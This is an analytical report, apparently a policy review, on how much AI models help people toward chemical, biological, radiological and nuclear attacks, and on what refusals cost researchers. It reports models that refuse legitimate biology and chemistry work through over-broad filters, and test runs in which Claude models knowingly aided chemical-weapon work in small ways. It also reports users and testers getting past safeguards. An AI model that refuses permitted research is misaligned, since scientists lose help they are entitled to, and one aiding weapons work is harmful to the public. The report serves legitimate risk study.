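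Of the 77 people with models, 4 completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them. Specialists and forecasters had expected success rates of 27% and 12%. The models didn't produce the large improvement that the written tests might suggest, but there were too few successes to rule out a moderate one. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

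Other measures slightly favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and the range includes both a slight disadvantage and a substantial benefit.

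A gain of 1.42 times at each of three independent stages would multiply the overall chance of success by about 2.9. The same statistical model estimated a gain of only 1.32 times for the whole core sequence, perhaps because the hardest task limited how much improvement elsewhere could help. So a company can't safely multiply results from separate tests to predict how a complete project would go.

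The trial also gives reason to doubt that a lack of practical know-how fully explains Aum Shinrikyo's failure. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that seeing a technique matters. But more than half the people without models managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to depend heavily on skills learned from a teacher. Models were less useful in a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, where they often gave wrong answers. Practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle, and more accurate models could remove some of the others.

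Smaller laboratory studies add little. Anthropic found no uplift in a 2024 pilot with eight people, but both groups did surprisingly well on its fairly basic tasks. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) had ten participants, too few for a firm conclusion, though its results tended to favour the group with AI. The UK AI Security Institute reports that novices in its studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong's team found no such link in the one task where they looked for it. Even a clear link wouldn't prove that the model caused the success, since determined people may both ask the model more questions and work harder at the task.

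Hong's trial also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory. It measured help with separate laboratory skills, which an attacker would have to combine with work that the participants did not have to do.

### Newer models and more skilled users

The Hong trial ended in August 2025, and several generations of models have come out since. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, describes tests with biologists who had PhDs but no weapons experience. In one test, they tried to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure, and graders checked for 18 kinds of error, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic reports that people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these errors, compared with 6.6 for people using an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and did significantly better than a group with only the internet. Nobody produced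 a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two of these errors.

In another trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. The graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. Experts are better able to recognise such ideas, so the model may help them more than it helps novices.

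Anthropic has since come to see the risk as more serious. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 placed Mythos 5 below the company's threshold for new chemical or biological weapons, but called this judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) went further, saying that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor biological capabilities that they "could not find anywhere else".

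Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biological questions blocked, which made the product less useful. Its willingness to accept that is a reason to think the company believes its own assessment, although outsiders can't properly check that assessment. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* asks Anthropic to run more trials with people and to commission independent risk assessments. The negative results from 2025 are therefore a weak guide to what current models can do, but no public laboratory trial has yet shown how much more these models help.

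### Why there is so little evidence

Researchers can't let participants carry out an attack, so every test uses a substitute, such as a written plan or a harmless laboratory task. Realistic substitutes are slow and expensive. Hong's team published in February 2026, six months after their last session. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the point that few studies have examined whether high scores on written tests lead to better work in a laboratory. Gupta's team draws on an earlier edition of that report, which described an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Governments and companies can act before they have good evidence, or wait for it and risk acting too late.

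Studies of uplift with human participants are scarcest outside biology. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier ones. Nine dealt wholly or mainly with biology, and the tenth, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, mixed the CBRN domains. None was a laboratory trial in chemistry. A developer that requires proof of serious uplift before adding chemical safeguards may wait a long time, even if the uplift exists, because hardly anyone is testing for it.

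### Misuse that Anthropic has found

Records of requests to models can reveal kinds of users whom the trials leave out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. They were working scientists, often with links to state institutions, who had got around the company's restrictions on where it offers its services. Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, since the same research could lead to medicines or vaccines.

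The safeguards had mixed results. In one case, a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. The service that had passed on the requests later used a competitor's more permissive model for what Claude refused. In another, the classifiers confined a bird flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In a third, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete application for research on the virus family that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the project was explicitly about weakening a virus.

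The last two cases involved toxins and venoms that don't spread between people. Anthropic's biological classifier let most of this work through by design, because the company built it to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These cases support the worry about substances on the border between chemistry and biology. None of the five users was a lone amateur, which also supports Hersman and Nelson's complaint that developers concentrate on such people.

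None of the seven kinds of misuse in Anthropic's account is chemical, radiological or nuclear. This is only weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because the company chose the most notable cases its monitoring had detected. It did find a procurement manager in Moscow who used Claude to help obtain goods with both civilian and military uses. The requests concealed who would receive the goods, and each looked ordinary by itself. The goods weren't CBRN materials, but the case shows that people already use models to get around controls on materials.

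Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 knowingly supported chemical weapon development "in small ways" when they operated a computer in Anthropic's tests. This is evidence that the models were sometimes willing to help, but not that their help would make chemical weapons easier to develop.

### Whether uplift follows severity

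In Amazon's tests, uplift was greatest for radiological weapons, which can kill the fewest people of the four types, and chemistry came closer to the threshold than biology did. There was no uplift in the nuclear test, but its scenario was too different to rank with the others. Because uplift didn't rise with severity, developers may not be able to set their priorities safely by severity alone.

One study of one model can't establish the opposite pattern either. Anthropic's planning trial and the studies by Zhang's team and the UK institute all found sizeable biological uplift on written tasks, but none made the same measurement in another domain. Newer models may also help more in biology than Amazon's did. The evidence supports only the conclusion that a weapon's severity doesn't predict how much a model will help someone obtain it, so a developer has to measure the two separately.

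A small uplift can matter more in biology than a large one elsewhere. If a model raises the chance of a pandemic by a thousandth of a percentage point and the pandemic would kill 10 million people, it adds 100 expected deaths. Amazon's ten-point rule would never detect a change that small. A test that requires the same gain in every domain therefore protects less where a successful attack would do the most harm.

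### Whether biological tests can stand in for chemistry

OpenAI uses biological tests to rate models' chemical ability, which assumes that ability in the two subjects rises together. Some evidence supports this. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on separate sets of more than 280 questions each in chemistry and biology, and in both subjects, leading models now beat experts with PhDs. Anthropic had two chemical weapons experts examine Mythos Preview and says their findings "mirror" those of its biological testers.

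That comparison is weak because only two experts tested the model in chemistry. More than a dozen tested it in biology, where the evaluation also included trials with participants and automated tests. The two groups also used different standards of harm, with the biological testers considering events much worse than COVID-19 and the chemical testers considering attacks with more than 3,000 casualties. Similar comments from the two groups therefore don't show that the model was equally close to enabling a disaster in both domains.

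The British results also show that models' abilities in biology and chemistry can improve on different schedules. Models overtook the biology experts first, and their performance in chemistry was still catching up in 2025. During such a gap, anyone who judges a model's chemistry ability from a biological test will overestimate it.

Amazon's study suggests that the error can also go the other way. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 69% of chemical cases but only 19% of biological ones. Different experts graded the two domains, so some of the gap may exist because the biologists graded more strictly. There was a similar gap between the radiological domain (68%) and the nuclear domain (26%). Grading is a less likely explanation for that gap because largely the same technical experts graded both. A company that had run only Amazon's biological test would have missed the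 near-threshold result in chemistry and the material uplift in the radiological domain.

Biological tests are an even worse guide to how well a company's safeguards work against other kinds of misuse. The UK AI Security Institute found ways past the safeguards of every system it tested. For biological misuse, this took experts 10 minutes with one model and more than 7 hours with another released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to get past, even in the same model. A strong result in biology may therefore reflect extra work the company has done there, and it gives little assurance about chemistry.

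Separate chemical tests can cost less than a laboratory trial. The British question sets show that testers can use the same method to compare models with experts in chemistry and biology. Although this comparison wouldn't measure uplift, it would show when models were becoming more capable in chemistry than in biology, and a company could then pay for a full chemistry trial.

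## Weighing frequent small attacks against rare large ones

Whether a small uplift in biology outweighs a large one in chemistry depends on how often people attempt each kind of attack, how often they succeed and how many people they kill. Researchers can roughly estimate these quantities for chemical attacks but not for a deliberate pandemic, whose unknown probability determines which domain ranks higher. The ranking also depends on the decision rule, so a law based on the number of incidents with more than 50 casualties and a company policy based on expected deaths can rank the same two risks in opposite orders.

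### The expected-harm formula

In symbols, the harm that Anterola and colleagues attribute to AI along one route to an attack is:

added harm = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)

N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. The label 1 marks values with AI, and 0 marks values without it. The total for a domain is the sum of the results for all its routes.

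AI can change any of the three terms, and the changes multiply. If a model raises each term by 20%, expected harm rises by 73%. Most uplift tests measure something close to P, so they would miss the added risk from a model that mainly led more people to attempt attacks.

The added harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply that harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that the public can use through the company's own servers. The factor is lower if the company vets its users and can be higher if the company publishes the weights.

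*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* applies the same three terms to catastrophic terrorism. It concludes that AI help with planning will probably increase both the number of attempts and their chance of success, while physical obstacles limit how much worse each attack becomes. These judgements cover only the direction of each effect, and the paper warns that the true effect could be much larger than predicted, particularly for biological attacks.

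### What incident records can supply

The best evidence on N comes from databases of past incidents. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2021) introduced one with 517 events from 1990 to 2017 in which non-state groups or individuals pursued or used CBRN weapons. The database belongs to START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. According to START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, the entries include attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots".

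Attackers used an agent in 224 of the 517 events, or 43%. That is an upper limit on the success rate, since many of those attacks hurt nobody. In the past plots that Amazon's team examined, the share was far higher for chemical weapons than for radiological ones.

START's newer event database breaks events down by domain. The table covers 1990 to 2020 and counts an event more than once if it involved more than one domain.

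| Domain | Events | Events a year | Deaths per event | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 434 | 14 | 2.2 | 31 |
| Biological | 123 | 4 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Radiological | 57 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Nuclear | 18 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Chemical attacks killed about 50 times as many people as biological ones. If a model doubled the number of chemical events and the average toll stayed the same, it would add about 31 deaths a year. Doubling the number of biological events would add less than one.

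These figures are the best numerical argument for giving chemistry more attention, but they provide almost no evidence about pandemics. Ricin, anthrax and botulinum toxin account for about two-thirds of the biological entries, so the average of 0.15 deaths mostly reflects agents that aren't contagious.

The records are also an unreliable guide to future attempts. Binder (2025) reports 593 events up to 2024, only 28 more than in the edition that ended in 2020. That is about 7 a year, compared with 18 a year previously, though the researchers may not have found all the recent cases yet.

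START's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) finds that non-state attackers generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and that sophisticated biological work is extremely uncommon and limited to crimes involving insiders. START keeps ordinary crimes in a separate database, so estimating N from the terrorism records alone leaves out the most skilled biological attackers in START's data.

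The worst event so far may not be the worst possible. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They want analysts to generate and refine catastrophic scenarios systematically, because analysts can't assign a probability to an event they haven't thought of.

### The missing number for biology

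Anterola and colleagues tried to fill in the formula for biology and could not. In cybersecurity they could check their estimates against victim surveys, breach reports and tests on simulated networks, but they had nothing comparable for any of the three terms in biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero. Nobody has observed an attacker complete the whole process, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can still offer estimates, but nobody can check them against real attacks.

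Breaking the problem into parts has limited value because the errors in each part can compound. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and multiply the chances of success at each. Suppose experts' best estimate for the whole chain is 1 in 100,000, but their estimate for each stage could be off by a factor of two in either direction. If all six errors went the same way, the true figure could be as high as about 1 in 1,600 or as low as 1 in 6.4 million. Independent errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical overall error of about fivefold. But experts who share a background and read the same literature may well err in the same direction at every stage.

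The chain can also understate the danger if an attacker has alternatives. If an attacker can complete a stage by any of three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of completing it is 27%. Anterola and colleagues regard the number of such alternatives as an open question.

They suggest that a future threshold could depend on a ratio instead, such as a doubling of the attacker's chance of success, once experts have supplied estimates for the hardest stages. A company could then act without knowing the original chance. But the ratio wouldn't help it compare biology with chemistry, because the original chances may be very different.

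### An invented comparison

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a chemical attack that kills 50 people. That is 0.02 × 50, or one expected death a year. Suppose it also adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a contagious release that kills a million people, which is ten expected deaths a year. The biological risk then causes ten times as many expected deaths, even though AI adds 2,000 times as much to the chance of the chemical attack. The table varies only the probability of the contagious release.

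| What AI adds to the yearly chance of a release that kills a million | Expected deaths a year | Compared with the chemical attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 times as many |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | Ten times as many |
| 1 in a million | 1 | Equal |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | A tenth as many |

Nobody can measure which row is right. Eighty years without a deliberate pandemic is far too short a record to rule any of them out. By the rule of thumb applied earlier, ruling out an annual chance higher than 1 in a million would take about three million years without an attack. Laboratory trials as small as Hong's can't show which row is right either.

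Uncertainty about the probability doesn't make the two risks equal, however. A sceptic might think the bottom row is 90% likely to be right and give the second row a 10% chance. The average is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.09 expected deaths, slightly more than for the chemical attack. To rank the chemical attack first on expected deaths, the sceptic has to be confident that the risk of a pandemic is tiny, rather than just doubt the higher figure.

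The same reasoning applies to chemistry, but less strongly. If one in 50 of the added chemical attacks killed 5,000 people, as a release from a large plant might, expected deaths from these attacks would rise from one a year to about three. A developer that compares only the typical chemical attack with the worst biological one biases the comparison.

### Minimising expected deaths

The simplest rule is to prevent as many expected deaths as possible, whatever the weapon. This treats every victim equally, but the ranking then depends on the number that Anterola and colleagues couldn't find.

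Forecasts about AI in general show how a small probability of a very large catastrophe can dominate expected harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of experts from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. For a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity, the median was 1% by 2050 if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly.

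A 62% chance of 50 deaths is 31 expected deaths, while a 1% chance of losing a tenth of the world's population is about 8 million. The smaller event could kill many more than 50 people, but hardly enough to close that gap. Halving the 1% chance would therefore change total expected deaths far more than any plausible change to the 62%. The survey doesn't show whether chemical or biological risk is greater, because it covered AI harms of all kinds and respondents thought infrastructure failures and cyberattacks were more likely causes than deliberate weaponisation.

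Critics of expected-value reasoning object that someone can always win the argument by imagining a bigger disaster. The world's population limits this, because a disaster can kill at most the roughly 8 billion people now alive, so one with a probability below 1 in 8 billion adds less than one expected death. But experts can't confidently estimate probabilities anywhere near that small, and the limit disappears for people who also count the future generations that an extinction would prevent.

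A developer applying the rule would also divide its effort according to how many deaths each safeguard would prevent, rather than in proportion to the size of each risk. In the invented example, a chemical classifier that stopped half of the added attacks would save half an expected life a year. A biological classifier would save the same number if it stopped only 5% of the added risk, perhaps because skilled attackers had other tools. A company could therefore accept that biology was ten times as dangerous and still have reason to spend as much on chemistry.

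### Giving extra weight to catastrophe

Some people think a disaster that kills a million is more than a million times as bad as one death. Hospitals, food supplies and governments might fail, causing further deaths and making recovery harder. Society can learn from a small attack and prevent the next one, but it might never recover from a sufficiently large one.

A developer could express this by raising the number of deaths to a power slightly above 1. With a power of 1.2, a disaster ten times as large counts about 16 times as much. In the invented example, the contagious release then outweighs the chemical attack by about 72 to 1 instead of 10 to 1. The release would still outweigh the attack until its added chance fell below about 1 in 7 million a year.

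The evidence gives no reason to choose an exponent of 1.2 over 1.1 or 1.5, and a higher exponent makes the ranking depend even more on the least certain estimates. The rule also values each victim of a small attack less than each victim of a large one, which is hard to defend to the families of those killed in small attacks. The case for the rule is weaker if the estimate of harm already includes deaths from collapsing hospitals and food shortages, because the extra weight would count those deaths twice.

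The weighting could also favor frequent small attacks. An essay in Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled terrorist attack could bring heavy-handed regulation, such as mandatory surveillance and limits on distributing models. If a government's reaction depends more on whether an attack happens than on its size, the first 50 deaths have much larger political consequences than the next 50. The essay calls for AI companies to give conventional weapons about as much importance as CBRN ones, which would extend the concern with smaller attacks beyond these four domains.

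Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Pricing these risks wouldn't make their probabilities any more certain, but a company that had to publish its prices would reveal how much extra weight it gave to a catastrophe. Outsiders could then check whether it used the same weight in every domain.

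### A fixed floor per incident

Under a fixed floor like California's, an incident with 51 deaths or serious injuries qualifies just as one with a million does. If a developer ranked risks only by the chance of passing that floor, chemistry would win the invented comparison by 2,000 to 1. (The chemical attack kills exactly 50 people, but it would almost certainly injure others seriously.)

A floor is practical because people can estimate the chance of a 50-casualty attack more easily than the chance of a pandemic. It also stops a company from dismissing an attack that kills 80 people by comparing it with a plague. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a biological threshold designed for COVID-19-scale disasters would miss attacks that the law already covers.

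California also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". A court might decide that an added chance of 1 in 100,000 a year was not material, even if the disaster would kill a million people. The law could then cover the chemical attack in the example but exclude the contagious release, although the release adds ten times as many expected deaths.

Attacks below the floor don't count, however many there are. The average chemical event in START's records killed about two people, so a model could double the number of such events and add 31 deaths a year without causing any incident that reached the floor. A per-incident floor can miss a lot of harm. In Anterola and colleagues' illustrative model of cyberattacks, AI adds about $68 billion in harm a year, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from phishing and other common attacks, most of which are individually far too small to count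 as catastrophes.

### Why the first major attack will probably be a smaller one

The first AI-assisted attack to pass the casualty or damage thresholds in some AI laws will probably not be a pandemic. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack might happen and covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks. One of its authors, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that he and his co-authors count an attack as major if it passes these thresholds.

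With the floor set that low, the first attack to reach it would probably be one of the smaller ones, because they are more common. If the pattern of past chemical and biological terrorism held, each tenfold increase in deaths would make an attack about a third as likely. Two-thirds of attacks that killed at least 50 people would then kill fewer than 500, and only about 1% would kill a million or more. These figures are extrapolated from small attacks, and the 1% is much less reliable than the two-thirds.

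The same pattern implies that most expected deaths come from the largest attacks. An attack ten times as deadly is a third as likely, so each tenfold step up in size adds more than three times as many expected deaths as the one before. Someone can therefore believe both that a chemical attack will probably come first and that biology deserves the strictest safeguards.

Terrorists' habits also suggest that smaller attacks are more likely. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* finds that terrorists prefer dependable, low-tech methods, and predicts that AI's effects will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Broekaert and Clarke think AI could make the worst cases much more severe but the more likely ones only moderately more severe. If both are right, most AI-assisted attacks will resemble earlier ones, and people will see little evidence that the larger danger is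 growing.

A smaller attack could serve as a warning. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute survey expected early disasters to lead governments to impose protections before anything killed a tenth of humanity. But after a chemical attack, governments would probably demand better chemical safeguards, which might do nothing about a contagious virus. In the invented example, AI has about an 18% chance of contributing to a chemical attack within ten years and a 1-in-10,000 chance of contributing to the contagious release. A company that adjusted its precautions only after disasters would almost certainly adjust its chemical precautions first, even if biology added far more expected deaths.

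Casper also predicts that a very large AI-enabled attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. If so, stricter chemical or biological filters at the most careful companies would do little to prevent it. A minimum standard shared across companies might then save more lives than further refining how any one company ranks the domains.

### Which rule supports which view

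| Rule | Result in the invented example | View it supports most |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | Biology leads if AI adds more than a 1-in-a-million chance a year | One standard for all four domains, with harm measured in the same unit |
| Give catastrophe extra weight (power of 1.2) | Biology leads down to about 1 in 7 million | Biology apart, though nuclear weapons may qualify too |
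| Count incidents above a floor of 50 casualties | Chemistry leads by 2,000 to 1 | Less concentration on pandemics |

Supporters of a shared standard can also cite California's 50-casualty floor, which is the same for all four domains. But a shared floor and a shared measure of expected deaths can lead to opposite priorities, so people who agree on "the same standard" may still disagree about what a developer should do first.

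None of these rules directly supports the view that each domain needs different instruments. Supporters of that view need to know how much each safeguard reduces the harm, which depends on who would otherwise control the materials, detect the attack or treat the victims. They can use expected deaths to compare a classifier with a vaccine stockpile or a guard at a chemical plant, but they can't choose among them based on the size of the danger alone.

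Adding nuclear weapons to the example weakens the case for treating biology as unique. If AI added a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of a nuclear war that killed 50 million people, the expected toll would be 50 deaths a year, five times the figure for the contagious release. Neither this probability nor the biological one can be measured.

The ranking of radiological weapons depends more on what the developer counts. Suppose AI added a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack like the larger one that Sandia modelled in New York. The expected number of immediate radiation deaths would be zero, but the evacuation would add 1.5 expected deaths a year, more than the chemical attack in the example. The expected economic loss would be $30 million a year. A developer would rank this attack last if it counted only immediate radiation deaths, but ahead of the chemical attack if it also counted evacuation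 deaths, even before considering the economic loss.

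## What refusals cost science, medicine and industry

Safeguards against attackers also block some legitimate users, and developers have to weigh that loss against the attacks they hope to prevent. The heaviest documented losses are in biology, where developers use their strictest filters. Some toxicologists and drug designers also lose help, partly because of filters meant for biology. The worry that a shared standard would restrict chemistry and nuclear science too much is therefore based more on prediction than on current practice.

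### Useful work that resembles weapons work

Many insecticides act on the same enzyme as nerve agents, so a chemist developing a pesticide that is safer for farm workers may ask some of the same questions as a poisoner. Toxicologists study how poisons work so that doctors can treat patients and regulators can set exposure limits. Drug chemists sometimes start from a poison. Anthropic's example is captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Safety engineers at factories and waterworks need to know how far a leak would spread and which chemicals workers must store apart.

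Work with radioactive sources is just as ordinary. Doctors use them to see inside the body and to treat tumours, medical physicists calculate the doses, and radiation-protection officers plan the shielding. Emergency crews need to recognise contamination quickly. At Goiânia, more than two weeks passed before anyone realised that radiation was making people ill. If someone in a similar accident asked a chatbot about a powder that glowed in the dark, a refusal could prolong the accident by withholding a warning that the powder might be radioactive.

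Reactor engineers and weapon designers use a good deal of the same physics. Inspectors have to know what a hidden enrichment plant looks like, and arms-control researchers study how one country could confirm that another had dismantled a warhead without learning its design. Far fewer people work in these fields than with chemicals, and the government already keeps the most sensitive details secret. A filter that covered only detailed weapon design would probably interfere with little civilian work, but one that covered nuclear physics in general would affect hospitals and power stations.

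In biology, the most useful research can be very similar to the most dangerous. To make a live vaccine against a pathogen, scientists have to grow that pathogen. Virologists study how viruses adapt to new hosts or escape immunity partly to recognise threatening variants and update vaccines, but the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

### How often models refuse biologists

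Over-refusal occurs when a model or its filter turns down a legitimate request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured it by giving AI agents 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might. One invented task asked for help producing a protein that an agent could recognise as a toxin only by examining an attached file.

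The team tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The combinations refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards. Nearly all of them refused legitimate work more often than hazardous work. Combinations that refused more of one also tended to refuse more of the other (a correlation of 0.91), which suggests that the filters were reacting to alarming words in both sets of tasks. Most refusals came from a separate filter that the company runs, before the model had worked on the task. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model declined only another 4%.

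The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filters. Wintermute and colleagues wrote the hazardous tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while many of the routine ones contained such words. They also say that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, so a cautious company might refuse some of them deliberately. Still, journals had already published the methods, so a company that refuses these tasks is stricter than the journals.

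*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 47 sets of three questions about protein design. Each set describes the same task for a harmless, a borderline and a potentially dangerous target. Given identical questions, the models ranged from refusing almost none to refusing about 95%. To measure whether a model was refusing the right questions, the team subtracted its refusal rate for harmless targets from its rate for dangerous ones, so a model that refuses everything or nothing scores zero.

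xAI's Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.79, although it ranked only seventh for total refusals. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it had become no better at detecting dangerous targets. Blocking more questions had therefore bought no extra protection on this test.

However, the two benchmarks score similar refusals in opposite ways. One of the "dangerous" questions in RefusalBench asks for a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, which could be a step towards an antidote. A model that refuses it gets a better score, whereas Wintermute and colleagues would count refusing their similar cobra-toxin task against the model. A company can therefore improve its model's results on one benchmark and worsen them on the other without making the model safer or more useful.

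Refusals do more damage when a model works through a long task by itself. If a filter wrongly stops 2% of harmless steps and its mistakes are independent, a harmless 50-step task would fail 64% of the time. A scientist can rephrase a single question if the model refuses it, but a day's work may be wasted if an agent stops overnight.

### Refusals in chemistry

Studies of how AI models handle chemistry questions show both too many refusals and too few. Weidener and colleagues cite an older test that used questions about controlled drugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of them, while a model from Mistral tried to answer them all. Whether a chemist got an answer therefore depended heavily on which company's model they used.

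Newer benchmarks are designed to penalise models both for refusing harmless requests and for answering dangerous ones. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026) has 282 molecules, of which 50 are harmless and the rest are poisons, explosives, chemical warfare agents, controlled drugs and substances banned in sport. Its score is the geometric mean of the share of harmless requests a model answers and the share of controlled ones it refuses, so a model that refuses everything scores zero. The benchmark treats refusal as correct for controlled drugs, which is debatable because some of them are common medicines.

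Safety training can also teach a model to avoid a type of question rather than a type of chemical. *SafeMol* (2026), which describes a way to train models that read molecular structures, examined cases where the trained model refused to give laboratory procedures for harmless molecules. These refusals had little to do with how closely the molecules resembled the hazardous ones in the training data, so a chemist couldn't avoid a refusal just by working on molecules unlike the hazardous ones.

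The best published figure for ordinary users is much more reassuring. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's first paper on its classifiers, tested them on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations and found that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Those refusals could still fall mostly on a few people. If 1% of the conversations had concerned research chemistry and all the extra refusals had been among them, the classifiers would have blocked 38% of them. The paper also checked for false positives on everyday and scientific chemistry questions.

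The published test of Anthropic's classifier included too few nuclear questions to show how often the classifier would flag questions from reactor engineers or radiotherapists.

### Researchers' complaints in 2025 and 2026

In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick describe a question about saponin, a soap-like substance. Laboratories use it to break open human cells in a patient's sample so that microbial DNA is easier to find. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did all four open-weight models they tried. Quick, who wrote the question, marked Opus 5's answer at 75% and the best two open-weight answers at 85%, one of which cost five cents.

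Constantinides also found Claude's filters erratic. In the same week that Opus refused a question about the structure of DNA, it freely discussed the genetics of dangerous viruses. Although one question marked by one expert can't show that open-weight models are generally better, it does show how easily a refused scientist can turn to a model whose maker can't monitor its use. The safeguard may therefore deprive the company of its best chance of noticing misuse. Three of the 19 models in RefusalBench refused hardly any requests, even from a separate set that any well-designed system should refuse.

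Other complaints come from countries where scientists have fewer alternatives. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a researcher whose laboratory wanted to answer the Nigerian government's call for Lassa fever vaccines reports that safeguards restricted the work. On OpenAI's forum, a user wrote in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* that broad limits add a barrier for scientists in Brazil and elsewhere who already have unequal access to software, reagents and institutional support. Such complaints show that the problem exists but not how common it is, because people rarely post about questions that a model answered.

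OpenAI and Anthropic accept part of the criticism. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Anthropic's near-total block on biology at the launch of Fable 5 became a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model*. Anthropic has said it knew the block would frustrate legitimate users, but argues that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months.

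The value of lost help is harder to estimate than the number of refusals. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards for vetted users, designed proteins for 12 targets and that nearly half of the designs bound to them in laboratory tests. Rates of 10–15% are typical in the field. A biologist without access to Mythos can still use one of the company's Opus models, so the loss is only the difference in performance between the two. The loss could be large in drug design, because each failed design uses laboratory time.

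### Why rare attackers mean many blocked users

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly honest people if attackers are very rare. Let p be the share of conversations that are harmful, s the share of harmful conversations that the classifier catches, and f the share of honest conversations that it wrongly blocks. The number of honest conversations blocked for each harmful one is then:

f × (1 − p) / (s × p)

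The table uses a classifier that catches 95% of harmful conversations.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Honest conversations blocked per harmful one, with a 1% false-positive rate | With a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | About 105 | About 11 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 1,050 | About 105 |
| 1 in a million | About 10,500 | About 1,050 |

In the middle row, catching every harmful conversation instead of 95% would reduce the number of false positives per harmful conversation caught from 1,050 to 1,000. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would reduce it to 105. Honest users would therefore benefit much more from a lower false-positive rate than from a slightly higher detection rate.

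Nobody knows what share of conversations in any domain is harmful. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning biological research efforts in 30 days of activity but couldn't tell whether the people behind them intended harm. If all 35 were innocent, blocking them would add to the false positives.

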